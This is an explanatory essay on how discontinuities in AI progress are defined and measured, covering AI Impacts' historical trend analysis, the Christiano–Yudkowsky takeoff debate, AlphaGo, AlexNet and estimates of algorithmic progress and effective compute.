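# Defining and measuring discontinuities in AI progress

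## What counts as a jump in AI progress

A discontinuity is a single step in technological progress that lands well above the level the earlier trend predicted. This definition follows *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI is a natural place to look for discontinuities because a new program or training method occasionally does something that most observers did not expect for years. It is harder to tell whether such an event broke a trend, because that depends on what the trend was and which quantity people were tracking.

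### Compute, loss and benchmarks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps many times. The size of the error is called the training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss on a word is about 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 25%, and about 0.69 if the probability was 50%. A lower loss means better prediction, but nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model can repair a broken program or translate a contract.

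*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, uses "compute" loosely for the processing power and hardware that go into developing and running AI. "Training compute" is a narrower term for the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training a large language model can take more than 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

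A developer who wants a better model can put more compute into the same method or find a better method. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. If last year's method needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and this year's needs half that, algorithmic progress has halved the compute required. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander looking back at two well-known forecasting models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. He wrote that they came close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year.

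Researchers usually use a benchmark to measure what a trained model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score, most often the percentage of correct answers. That percentage cannot exceed 100, and models quickly get close to the limit. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

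### A step, an acceleration, and fast progress on trend

Three patterns of progress get the name "jump" in ordinary talk, and only one of them is a discontinuity. Suppose that some measure of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year, and that the yearly readings then go

10, 20, 30, 70, 80, 90.

In the fourth year, the trend predicted 40, but the measure reached 70. The extra 30 points equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate of 10 points a year, so this was a three-year discontinuity. Afterwards, the measure returned to that rate, so its lead over the old trend stayed at 30 points.

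Now take the series

10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90.

Here the yearly gain doubles to 20 points after the third year and stays there. This is an acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. No single year looks remarkable, and the first reading after the change is only 10 points above the old trend, which a forecaster could easily put down to luck. Both series stand at 90 in the sixth year, but the step implies a reading of 100 in the seventh and the acceleration implies 110. The gap widens by 10 points every year after that, so a forecaster who mistakes one for the other will be further off each year.

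The third pattern involves no break at all:

1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243.

Each reading is three times the previous one, so anybody who had noticed the tripling could have predicted the whole row, including the last year's gain of 162 points, which is twice the level before it. A forecaster who extrapolated in a straight line would do worse. Having seen the measure go from 3 to 9, they would add another 6 and expect 15. The actual reading of 27 is 12 points higher, or two years of progress at the expected rate of 6 points a year. The same thing happens every year after that, so the forecaster would record a two-year discontinuity annually even though the growth is perfectly regular.

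Two posts on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, illustrate this third pattern. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can observe it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, even though the growth rate is the same. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still too steep to ski down safely. In Davidson's model, which that post discusses, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

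AI Impacts points out that a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would come only a little faster than the one before. But if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it might not notice the difference between this and a discontinuity.

### One event on several scales

There is no single agreed measure of AI capability, though all of these series assumed one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, ran into this problem almost at once in a long written exchange. Christiano asked whether one could at least measure how fast AI systems improved from one year to the next. Yudkowsky replied that he had no idea what the vertical axis of such a graph would be. Christiano offered two candidates: the compute that a given task requires,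 which falls as technology improves, and the quality of the output, or even the revenue, that a fixed amount of resources yields. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to know but saw no obvious link to anything important.

Researchers have since settled mostly on three measures, which may not agree. The first is the compute-equivalent gain, an estimate of how much more training compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. The second is the score on a benchmark. The third is a capability index, a single number for each model estimated from its scores on many benchmarks.

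Suppose a laboratory trains one model a year, always with 10^24 FLOP. This year it tries a new method that mainly stops the model from making slips in long calculations. Long calculations are a small part of the training text, so the training loss improves only modestly. Last year's method would have needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss, so the new method is twice as compute-efficient. If the laboratory's methods have been doubling in efficiency every year, the new one is exactly on trend.

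The result is very different on a benchmark made up entirely of long calculations, where the new model scores 54%. The laboratory's previous score was 12% and had been rising by 6 points a year, so the trend predicted 18%. The new model is 36 points above that prediction, a discontinuity of six years. On an older benchmark of short sums, the score rises only from 98% to 99%, because the previous model already got almost everything right. A capability index that combines these two tests with several dozen others rises by 13 points instead of the usual 10, which puts the model less than four months ahead of the trend.

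All of these figures are correct. The laboratory made a six-year jump in long calculation and had a fairly normal year in everything else. A newspaper that reported only the 54% would give readers the wrong idea of the laboratory's progress in those other areas.

Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, also improved unevenly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that they were much better than their predecessors at mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can easily check the answer, but that this skill did not at first carry over to errands such as booking a flight or organizing an event. One senior employee of an AI company took this as a reason to expect general AI later, because a spillover from checkable tasks to all the others had been one plausible route to very rapid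 gains. By January 2026, many people thought that new models and tools from Anthropic were already closing the gap. Even so, a chart of mathematics scores and a chart of completed errands would have supported opposite conclusions about the same models.

### Why forecasters care

Much of the interest in discontinuities concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. AI Impacts lists three things that a discontinuity on the way to AGI would make more likely: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could resist it; a single deployment that decides the whole outcome; and other events happening very suddenly, with little warning. The group thinks the first two arguably require a large discontinuity, so the effort worth spending on them depends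 on how likely one is. It thinks the probability is low, because single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare in any technology. It has found no convincing argument that AGI will be an exception, though it regards the question as open.

Whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt also affects what kind of preparation makes sense. Astral Codex Ten explains that if AI gradually approaches and passes human ability, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and learn from their mistakes, and governments have time to react. The drawback is that no one is in charge, and the outcome emerges from political and commercial competition. If the change is abrupt, whoever builds the first such system may control what follows, but the methods for keeping it safe must be ready beforehand, with no chance to refine them by trial and error on the system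 itself. People who expect gradual progress therefore have reason to work on institutions, while those who expect an abrupt change have reason to focus on getting the technical details right in advance.

Good measurements are useful whichever of these expectations is right. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as they occur, rather than only extend existing trends. They argue that an annual assessment would come too late if AI advances as quickly as some forecasters think.

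### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that progress will be smooth. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that anyone who can build a very powerful system could have built a slightly weaker one a little earlier, and that the weaker one would already have been worth a great deal. When many people are trying to improve some measure of performance, somebody will make each intermediate improvement as soon as it is possible, which leaves little room for a latecomer to make a large one all at once. Big jumps should therefore occur mainly on problems that few people have worked on. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he applied this to Go, the board game at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Individual programmers had worked on computer Go before a large and well-funded team arrived. He expects the opposite conditions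 in the run-up to transformative AI, when any newcomer would face an industry with trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it. He also predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would be rapid even on this view, and Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

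Yudkowsky's central objection is that smooth progress in a technology need not produce smooth progress in what the technology can do. His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of neutrons changes by a constant multiplication factor each generation. With a factor of 0.999, ten thousand generations reduce the neutrons to less than a twenty-thousandth of their original number. With a factor of 1.001, they multiply almost 22,000-fold. The two factors differ by only 0.2%, so a graph of the multiplication factor would show nothing of interest. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in AlphaGo, which added only a small amount to the AI techniques of its day and still broke the trend in Go, and in Bitcoin, since no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He argues that people can always find precursors in hindsight, and some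 curve that fits them, but that this doesn't help predict when the decisive piece will arrive, and that the steady growth of shipping or chip manufacturing helps even less.

The chain reaction proves that thresholds of this kind can exist, but it does not show that AI research contains one, or how often technologies do. Christiano has better evidence on frequency, but it comes from crowded, competitive industries and bears on AI only if AI resembles them. Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a direct test when they discussed AI that improves AI. Christiano expects such systems to overtake human researchers once they are about as fast as the humans, so the pace at the handover would be roughly the pace people are used to. He asked why the machines would take over only once they could double their abilities in ten seconds, and not when doubling still took a year. Yudkowsky answered that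 he did not know what "roughly as fast as the humans" would mean for a strange and lopsided prototype, which is again the problem of the missing vertical axis.

The choice of horizontal axis was also in dispute. Christiano proposed to judge progress in Go by plotting Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, against either time or research spending, and he guessed that the trend would roughly hold. Yudkowsky asked what would follow if the curve was smooth only because DeepMind had suddenly spent far more than anyone before it. In that case, the same games would show a discontinuity when plotted against time but steady progress when plotted against spending. Christiano accepted that the result depended on how playing strength responds to spending, and said that one would need to know this relationship to predict the effect of replacing a single programmer with a large team.

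## Measuring a jump in years of past progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about both axes of the graph. AI Impacts has kept time on the horizontal axis and tried many measures on the vertical one. Its researchers collected historical records for ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and other technologies, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance arrived. The answer depends on what they choose to measure and how they extend that trend.

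### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts by choosing a metric, because one invention can affect many. A new cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fiber from the seeds, may change the pounds of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaned cotton and the number of injuries, and progress may be abrupt on one of these and smooth on another. The group excludes metrics that nobody cares about or that somebody could have constructed to contain a jump, such as seltzer deliveries to one street around the time one household found a cheap grocery. It also excludes a metric's first rise above zero, because every new product causes one. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate.

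The researchers then decide what the trend was before each new data point. They normally choose between a straight line, which adds the same amount every year, and an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year. In unclear cases they lean toward the exponential. The past rate is the average rate between the first and last points of the period they have chosen, and they need at least two earlier points to calculate it. For a straight-line trend, the size of the discontinuity is

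(new value − last value) / (past rate per year) − years since the last value.

In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a 95-year discontinuity. If the metric had reached only 610, the gain would equal five years of progress in five years, so there would be no discontinuity. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, a metric that stays flat for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once also has a discontinuity of zero.

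The choice of curve matters less here than one might expect. If the researchers had modeled the same history as exponential growth of a third of a percent a year, the jump would have been 81 years. The choice matters much more for the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. The group had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships. A hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, also fits those warships, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size.

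AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. It separately labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. Many jumps fail this test because the earlier data are too sparse or noisy to establish a trend.

After one jump, the researchers do not expect much faster progress from then on, but after two in a row they generally start a new trend at the third point. Suppose that the metric in the example had been at 400 a century before it reached 600, and that after the jump to 800 it kept gaining 200 units every five years. From the start of the record to the 800 reading, the average rate is 400 units in 105 years, or about 3.8 a year. At that rate, the next rise, to 1,000, is worth 52.5 years of progress. Because it took only five years,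 it counts as a 47.5-year discontinuity. The researchers would then adopt the new rate of 40 units a year, and the rise to 1,200 would be exactly on schedule.

An acceleration can thus show up as a pair of discontinuities. Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a real example. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts jumped by 26, 140 and 10 years of past progress in 1986 and 1987, and AI Impacts puts the rate of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year before the 140-year jump and 5.7 afterwards. An acceleration can also go undetected by this method. The land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164 at about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, yet no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history.

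### What the historical search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, spread across 20 of the trends. Thirty-nine of the jumps were a century or more, but only 14 of those were robust, and they came from ten events. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead in how fast a military payload could cross. Ships had held that record until aircraft had enough range for the trip. By then aircraft were several times faster, so gradual progress in flight produced a sudden jump in crossing speed.

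Famous inventions often left no jump. Penicillin, for instance, did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its trend. The kind of metric made a large difference. Of the 88 jumps, 73 occurred in 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Six other trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and these had two jumps between them, neither as large as a century of past progress. This fits Christiano's argument about crowded fields, since people usually work harder on a product's main purpose than on any one of its features, though six trends is a very small sample.

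Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. The researchers had gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and deliberately looked where jumps seemed likely, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The search does show that jumps are not extremely rare. AI Impacts had verified around five advances worth more than ten years when it first wrote that they seldom occur, and the later count includes 20 robust ones.

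These figures are also hard to apply to AI. AI Impacts reports an average of 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, and also that 1.4% of new data points were discontinuities of this kind. For an AI benchmark on which twenty models a year set a new record, the yearly figure implies one such jump in a thousand years, while the figure per data point implies one in less than four. Neither can serve as a base rate for a field with several releases a month, because both come from a history in which new records were often years or decades apart.

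### Converting an efficiency gain into years

Algorithmic progress accumulates by multiplication, so its natural trend is exponential and the calculation needs logarithms. Let *r* be the factor by which methods become more efficient in a typical year. If *r* is 3, each year's methods need a third of the training compute that the previous year's needed for the same result. After *n* years of this, methods are *r*^*n* times as efficient. A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of *G* over the best earlier one is therefore worth the number of years for which

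*r*^*n* = *G*, or *n* = ln(*G*) / ln(*r*).

As before, one must subtract the years that have passed since the earlier method appeared:

size in years = ln(*G*) / ln(*r*) − years elapsed.

With *r* at 3, a ninefold gain after two years is a jump of 2 − 2 = 0 years, which is correct because tripling twice gives a ninefold gain. The table below assumes that no time has passed, so it shows the largest jump each gain could represent.

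| Yearly trend factor *r* | Size of a 10× gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | about 59,000× |
| 6 | 1.3 years | about 60 million× |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 billion× |

The same tenfold gain equals about half as many years of past progress at *r* = 10 as at *r* = 3, because ordinary progress would have delivered it sooner on the faster trend. An *r* of 3 matches Scott Alexander's figure of about 200% a year, but estimates differ considerably, and uncertainty in *r* makes the size of the jump uncertain too. The discontinuity excludes the time since the previous best method, so if *r* is 3 and a tenfold gain arrives after a year, the discontinuity is 1.1 years rather than 2.1.

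### Whether ten years is the right threshold for AI

From the table, a ten-year jump in efficiency seems close to unattainable, and the hundred-year category is meaningless here. At *r* = 3, a hundred-year jump would require a gain of about 5 × 10^47, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train by the old method would need less than one arithmetic operation by the new one.

Other AI metrics have similar limits. On a benchmark where scores have been rising by 20 percentage points a year, a model that went from 10% to 100% overnight would be only 4.5 years ahead, and no later model could score higher. Training compute has no such ceiling, but money limits it. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* considers the period up to 2018, when the compute in the largest training runs was doubling about every 3.5 months. A project that suddenly used ten thousand times as much compute as any before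 it would have been less than four years ahead of that trend. The group concluded that the trend could not last much more than a decade unless the world economy began to grow at least tenfold every year, so nobody could have paid for a ten-year jump.

The threshold may still be worth keeping, because a fixed number of calendar years lets researchers compare AI with bridges and explosives, which was the purpose of the exercise. A much lower threshold would also pick up a lot of noise, because at *r* = 3 any threefold gain in efficiency that comes immediately after the previous method counts as a one-year jump.

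But the ten-year threshold is a poor guide to how much a jump would matter. A three-year discontinuity could skip the whole transition from partial to full automation in Davidson's model without counting as substantial. For AI, it is better to report the jump's size in years, with the uncertainty in the trend, than to ask whether it passed the threshold.

### Chess and image recognition

Chess has the longest good record of any AI task. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes Elo ratings based on the results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three-quarters of the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018, with one visible jump in 2008, equal to four years of past progress. The group's essay on AGI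 dates the jump to 2007 and puts its size at a little over five years, which is still well short of ten.

Part of the step came from faster hardware. The association had just moved some chess programs from a 1,200 MHz computer to a much faster one, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Katja Grace, whose analysis AI Impacts quotes, separated the two effects by looking at two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware. Those lists also jumped, so the software had improved, but they jumped by roughly 120 points less. The average program on the Swedish list also gained about 120 points at the time.

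AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition in labeling photographs, did far more than Rybka to change what AI researchers worked on. The winning programs mislabeled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet mislabeled 16.4%, an improvement of 9.4 points. At the previous year's rate, that improvement would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so the discontinuity was about three years.

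AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this figure and two others. A raw error rate is unlikely to fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. The jump was four years if the logarithm of the error rate changes steadily, and six years if the reciprocal (one divided by the error rate) does. All three figures rest on a trend of only two points. If the 2010 winner had mislabeled 30.6% of the images, the earlier rate of progress would have been twice as high and the jump in the raw error rate only one year. AlexNet was certainly ahead of the previous year's pace, but nobody can say confidently how far it was ahead of a trend.

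### AlphaGo

Go was not among the 38 trends, although it is the case people most often cite as a discontinuity in AI. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It won its more famous match, against Lee Sedol, the following March. By 2017, DeepMind had a much stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to measure the jump in Go programs' strength. He used stones, the extra pieces a weaker player may place on the board before the game begins. One stone is roughly the gap between neighboring amateur ranks, called dan. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the best ones stood at four or five dan in 2012. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more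 computing power during play. On these figures, AlphaGo was at most about a year ahead of the earlier trend. AlphaGo Zero, which Christiano calls AlphaZero, gained another eight stones, and he estimated that it was five or six years ahead.

Yudkowsky distrusted the choice of unit. He said that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone might have searched the record afterward for a scale on which AlphaGo looked predictable. He thought that going from amateur five dan to the top professional rank in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the 2012 programs had been five dan outside narrow test conditions. Christiano replied that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed difference of 230 Elo points.

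Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo and got a result closer to Yudkowsky's position. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and some more because programs that mostly play themselves tend to get inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. His final guess was ten years, twice what he had first granted.

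That would put AlphaGo Zero right at the threshold for a substantial discontinuity, but only if progress is measured from 2012. AI Impacts measures each data point from the one before. Measured from the version that beat Fan Hui, the last eight stones are worth about 1,840 Elo points. That is nine years of past progress in two years, a jump of seven years. A laboratory that publishes intermediate versions can therefore split one substantial discontinuity into several smaller ones and still reach the same final performance.

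The earlier trend of about one stone a year is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading early programs, that the older data are poor. Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no proper ratings until they began playing people on an online server.

Most of the remaining dispute concerns money and hardware. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the match with Lee, noted that the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best previous programs. Adding hardware raised it from about 2,200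 Elo points to well over 3,000, from amateur to professional strength. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. Other programs were already improving quickly with neural networks, and Facebook's had gained two or three dan in a few months.

Carl Shulman, who also researches the future of AI, agreed with Christiano in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He accepted the figure for the earlier Go trend and stressed that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go. More generally, he thought that software progress on measures such as Elo had never been uneven enough to produce ten years of gains in one. He had backed this view with a bet that AlphaGo would beat Lee. The bet is only modest evidence for the long-run trend because he placed it after the Fan Hui match and relied partly on that result.

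Whether to adjust AlphaGo's jump for DeepMind's spending depends on the question being asked. A researcher who wanted to know whether DeepMind had found an unusually good method needed to make the adjustment, but a professional player who only wanted to know when machines would win did not. Brundage thought the evidence left open whether the method was unusually good. He allowed that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of reported performance, but argued that people should have expected a large company to beat a trend set by small teams.

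Some forecasts made before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one were more accurate than later accounts suggest. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected a computer victory to take another decade. But Michael Bowling, who had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted a date of 2015, one year too early, though the slowdown after 2011 would probably have led him to choose a later date. Brundage also made a projection by plotting AlphaGo's rating against its hardware. When he extended the line from two seconds of thought per move to about five minutes, it reached roughly 3,500 points, which was Lee's level.

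## Measuring progress by the training compute it saves

AlphaGo's rating depended on both DeepMind's hardware and its methods, so the rating alone could not show how good the methods were. Researchers can separate the two by holding performance fixed and measuring how much training compute a better method saves. They estimate the yearly trend factor *r* from the same kind of comparison.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

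Suppose that a laboratory replaces an old training method *A* with a new method *A′*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as the function *f*(*C*) for which

training *A′* with *C* / *f*(*C*) gives the same performance as training *A* with *C*.

Here *C* is the old method's training compute. A "method" is everything about how developers train the network, including its design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the balance between network size and data. If the old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0 and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. The definition uses a function because the gain may change with the amount of compute.

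Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain over a fixed reference method. Suppose the laboratory also triples its training compute to 3 × 10^24 FLOP and uses the new method. If the gain is still 4 at that scale, the run's effective compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the training compute the old method would need to perform equally well. The laboratory's effective compute has therefore increased twelvefold.

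Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to the whole field. They imagined researchers trying to match 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 models, with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those six years, and they estimated that methods had become 25 times as efficient, which together imply a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's summary of the work, compares this to adjusting money for inflation, since a FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012.

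### Why forecasters prefer it to a score

A saving in training compute means the same thing on any task and, unlike accuracy, isn't capped at 100%. Scores come in many units, and equal gains in the same unit may not be equally impressive. In Hernandez and Brown's example, raising accuracy on a test from 89% to 94% cuts the errors by a little less than half, while raising it from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts them 500-fold. Benchmarks also saturate faster than they used to. Programs took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

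Forecasters can also multiply the efficiency gain from better algorithms by the other sources of growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, which together match the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. Including better algorithms, the paper conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts yearly growth at fivefold for training compute and two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency, which would make effective compute grow between 10 and 30 times a year.

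Multiplying gains over many years is riskier because it can overstate total progress. Some improvements in AI help only with the tasks or kinds of model that people care about at the time. Similarly, if a farm's apple harvest grows tenfold one year, its orange harvest the next and its pear harvest the year after, the farm does not have a thousand times as much fruit.

### What it leaves out

Training compute normally means the compute used in the final training run. It excludes failed experiments, the search for a good design, and inference, which is the computation a finished model does each time somebody uses it. Leaving out inference matters for reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in training compute, but these models also cost much more to run because they generate long chains of intermediate steps. A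 user who pays for every answer may therefore not regard the improvement as a tenfold saving.

Most estimates also miss much of post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Developers publish little about how much compute it takes. In a 2026 essay on software progress, the research group Epoch AI reports estimates of 5× to 30× for individual post-training improvements, but says there is too little public data to estimate a yearly trend.

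Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold if one ignores the teacher's compute, as researchers usually do, but DistilBERT could not have existed without the teacher. Epoch AI points out that this makes effective compute a partly meaningless measure for distilled models. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it does not let a developer reach new ones with the same 10^25 FLOP.

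Companies can also buy better data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, none of which appears in a count of FLOP. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that compute doesn't explain, because most of it comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training recipes from different years with datasets from different years. They found that the data had contributed more, though they cautioned against concluding that the work on models had mattered much less. A company's compute-equivalent gain may therefore reflect data that any rival with enough money could buy.

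### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

The simplest way to estimate the yearly rate is to choose a score and record the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, which put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the ImageNet photographs in their test. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and calculated the compute each one needed to match AlexNet by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them.

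By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as much compute on each pass. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year. Progress was faster on some other tasks. A year after AlphaGo Zero, its more general successor AlphaZero matched it at Go with an eighth of the compute.

Even this direct measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The choice of benchmark and target score matters much more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an older method can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. The older method might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, so newer methods seem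 to save a great deal. These choices can change the estimated rate about tenfold.

Researchers can start tracking the compute needed to reach a score only after some model has reached it, so their estimate excludes the advances that first made the score possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that these advances account for most progress. Scaling up DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play video games, might have taken a thousand times as much compute, or more, to match AlphaGo. Nobody ran that experiment, so estimates of compute savings omit the gain. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for discontinuities, which are most likely to occur when a capability first appears.

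Data on recent models are also sparse. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that saving becomes a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI dismisses such figures as outliers, but they show how unreliable a trend based on two or three models can be.

### Fitting a model of compute, date and performance

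Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used many models at once, including ones that never reached the same score. They started from an established formula for the loss *L* of a language model with *N* parameters and *D* words or word fragments of training data:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*.

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, at speeds that depend on the exponents *α* and *β*. To represent better methods, the researchers replaced *N* and *D* with effective amounts that grow every year even if the real ones do not:

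*N*_eff = *N* · exp(*at*) and *D*_eff = *D* · exp(*bt*),

where *t* is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of exp(*a* + *b*) each year, and it halves every ln(2) / (*a* + *b*) years.

Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the language models' losses on two standard collections of text. The required compute halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Methods became 2.7 times as efficient each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The trend implies a gain of about 22,000× if extended over 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues caution that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000× in their data.

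Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress changed by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but other dividing years made little difference. They found no strong evidence of a large acceleration, though the test could have missed a smaller one. Because the model assumes steady growth on either side of the chosen year, it also provides little evidence about any single step. They recommend experiments to measure individual innovations.

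Another assumption is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate by using more data, large datasets will seem less useful than they are, because the laboratories using them have worse methods. The fitted model will then underestimate the benefit of data and overestimate the improvement in methods over time. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, both errors are reversed.

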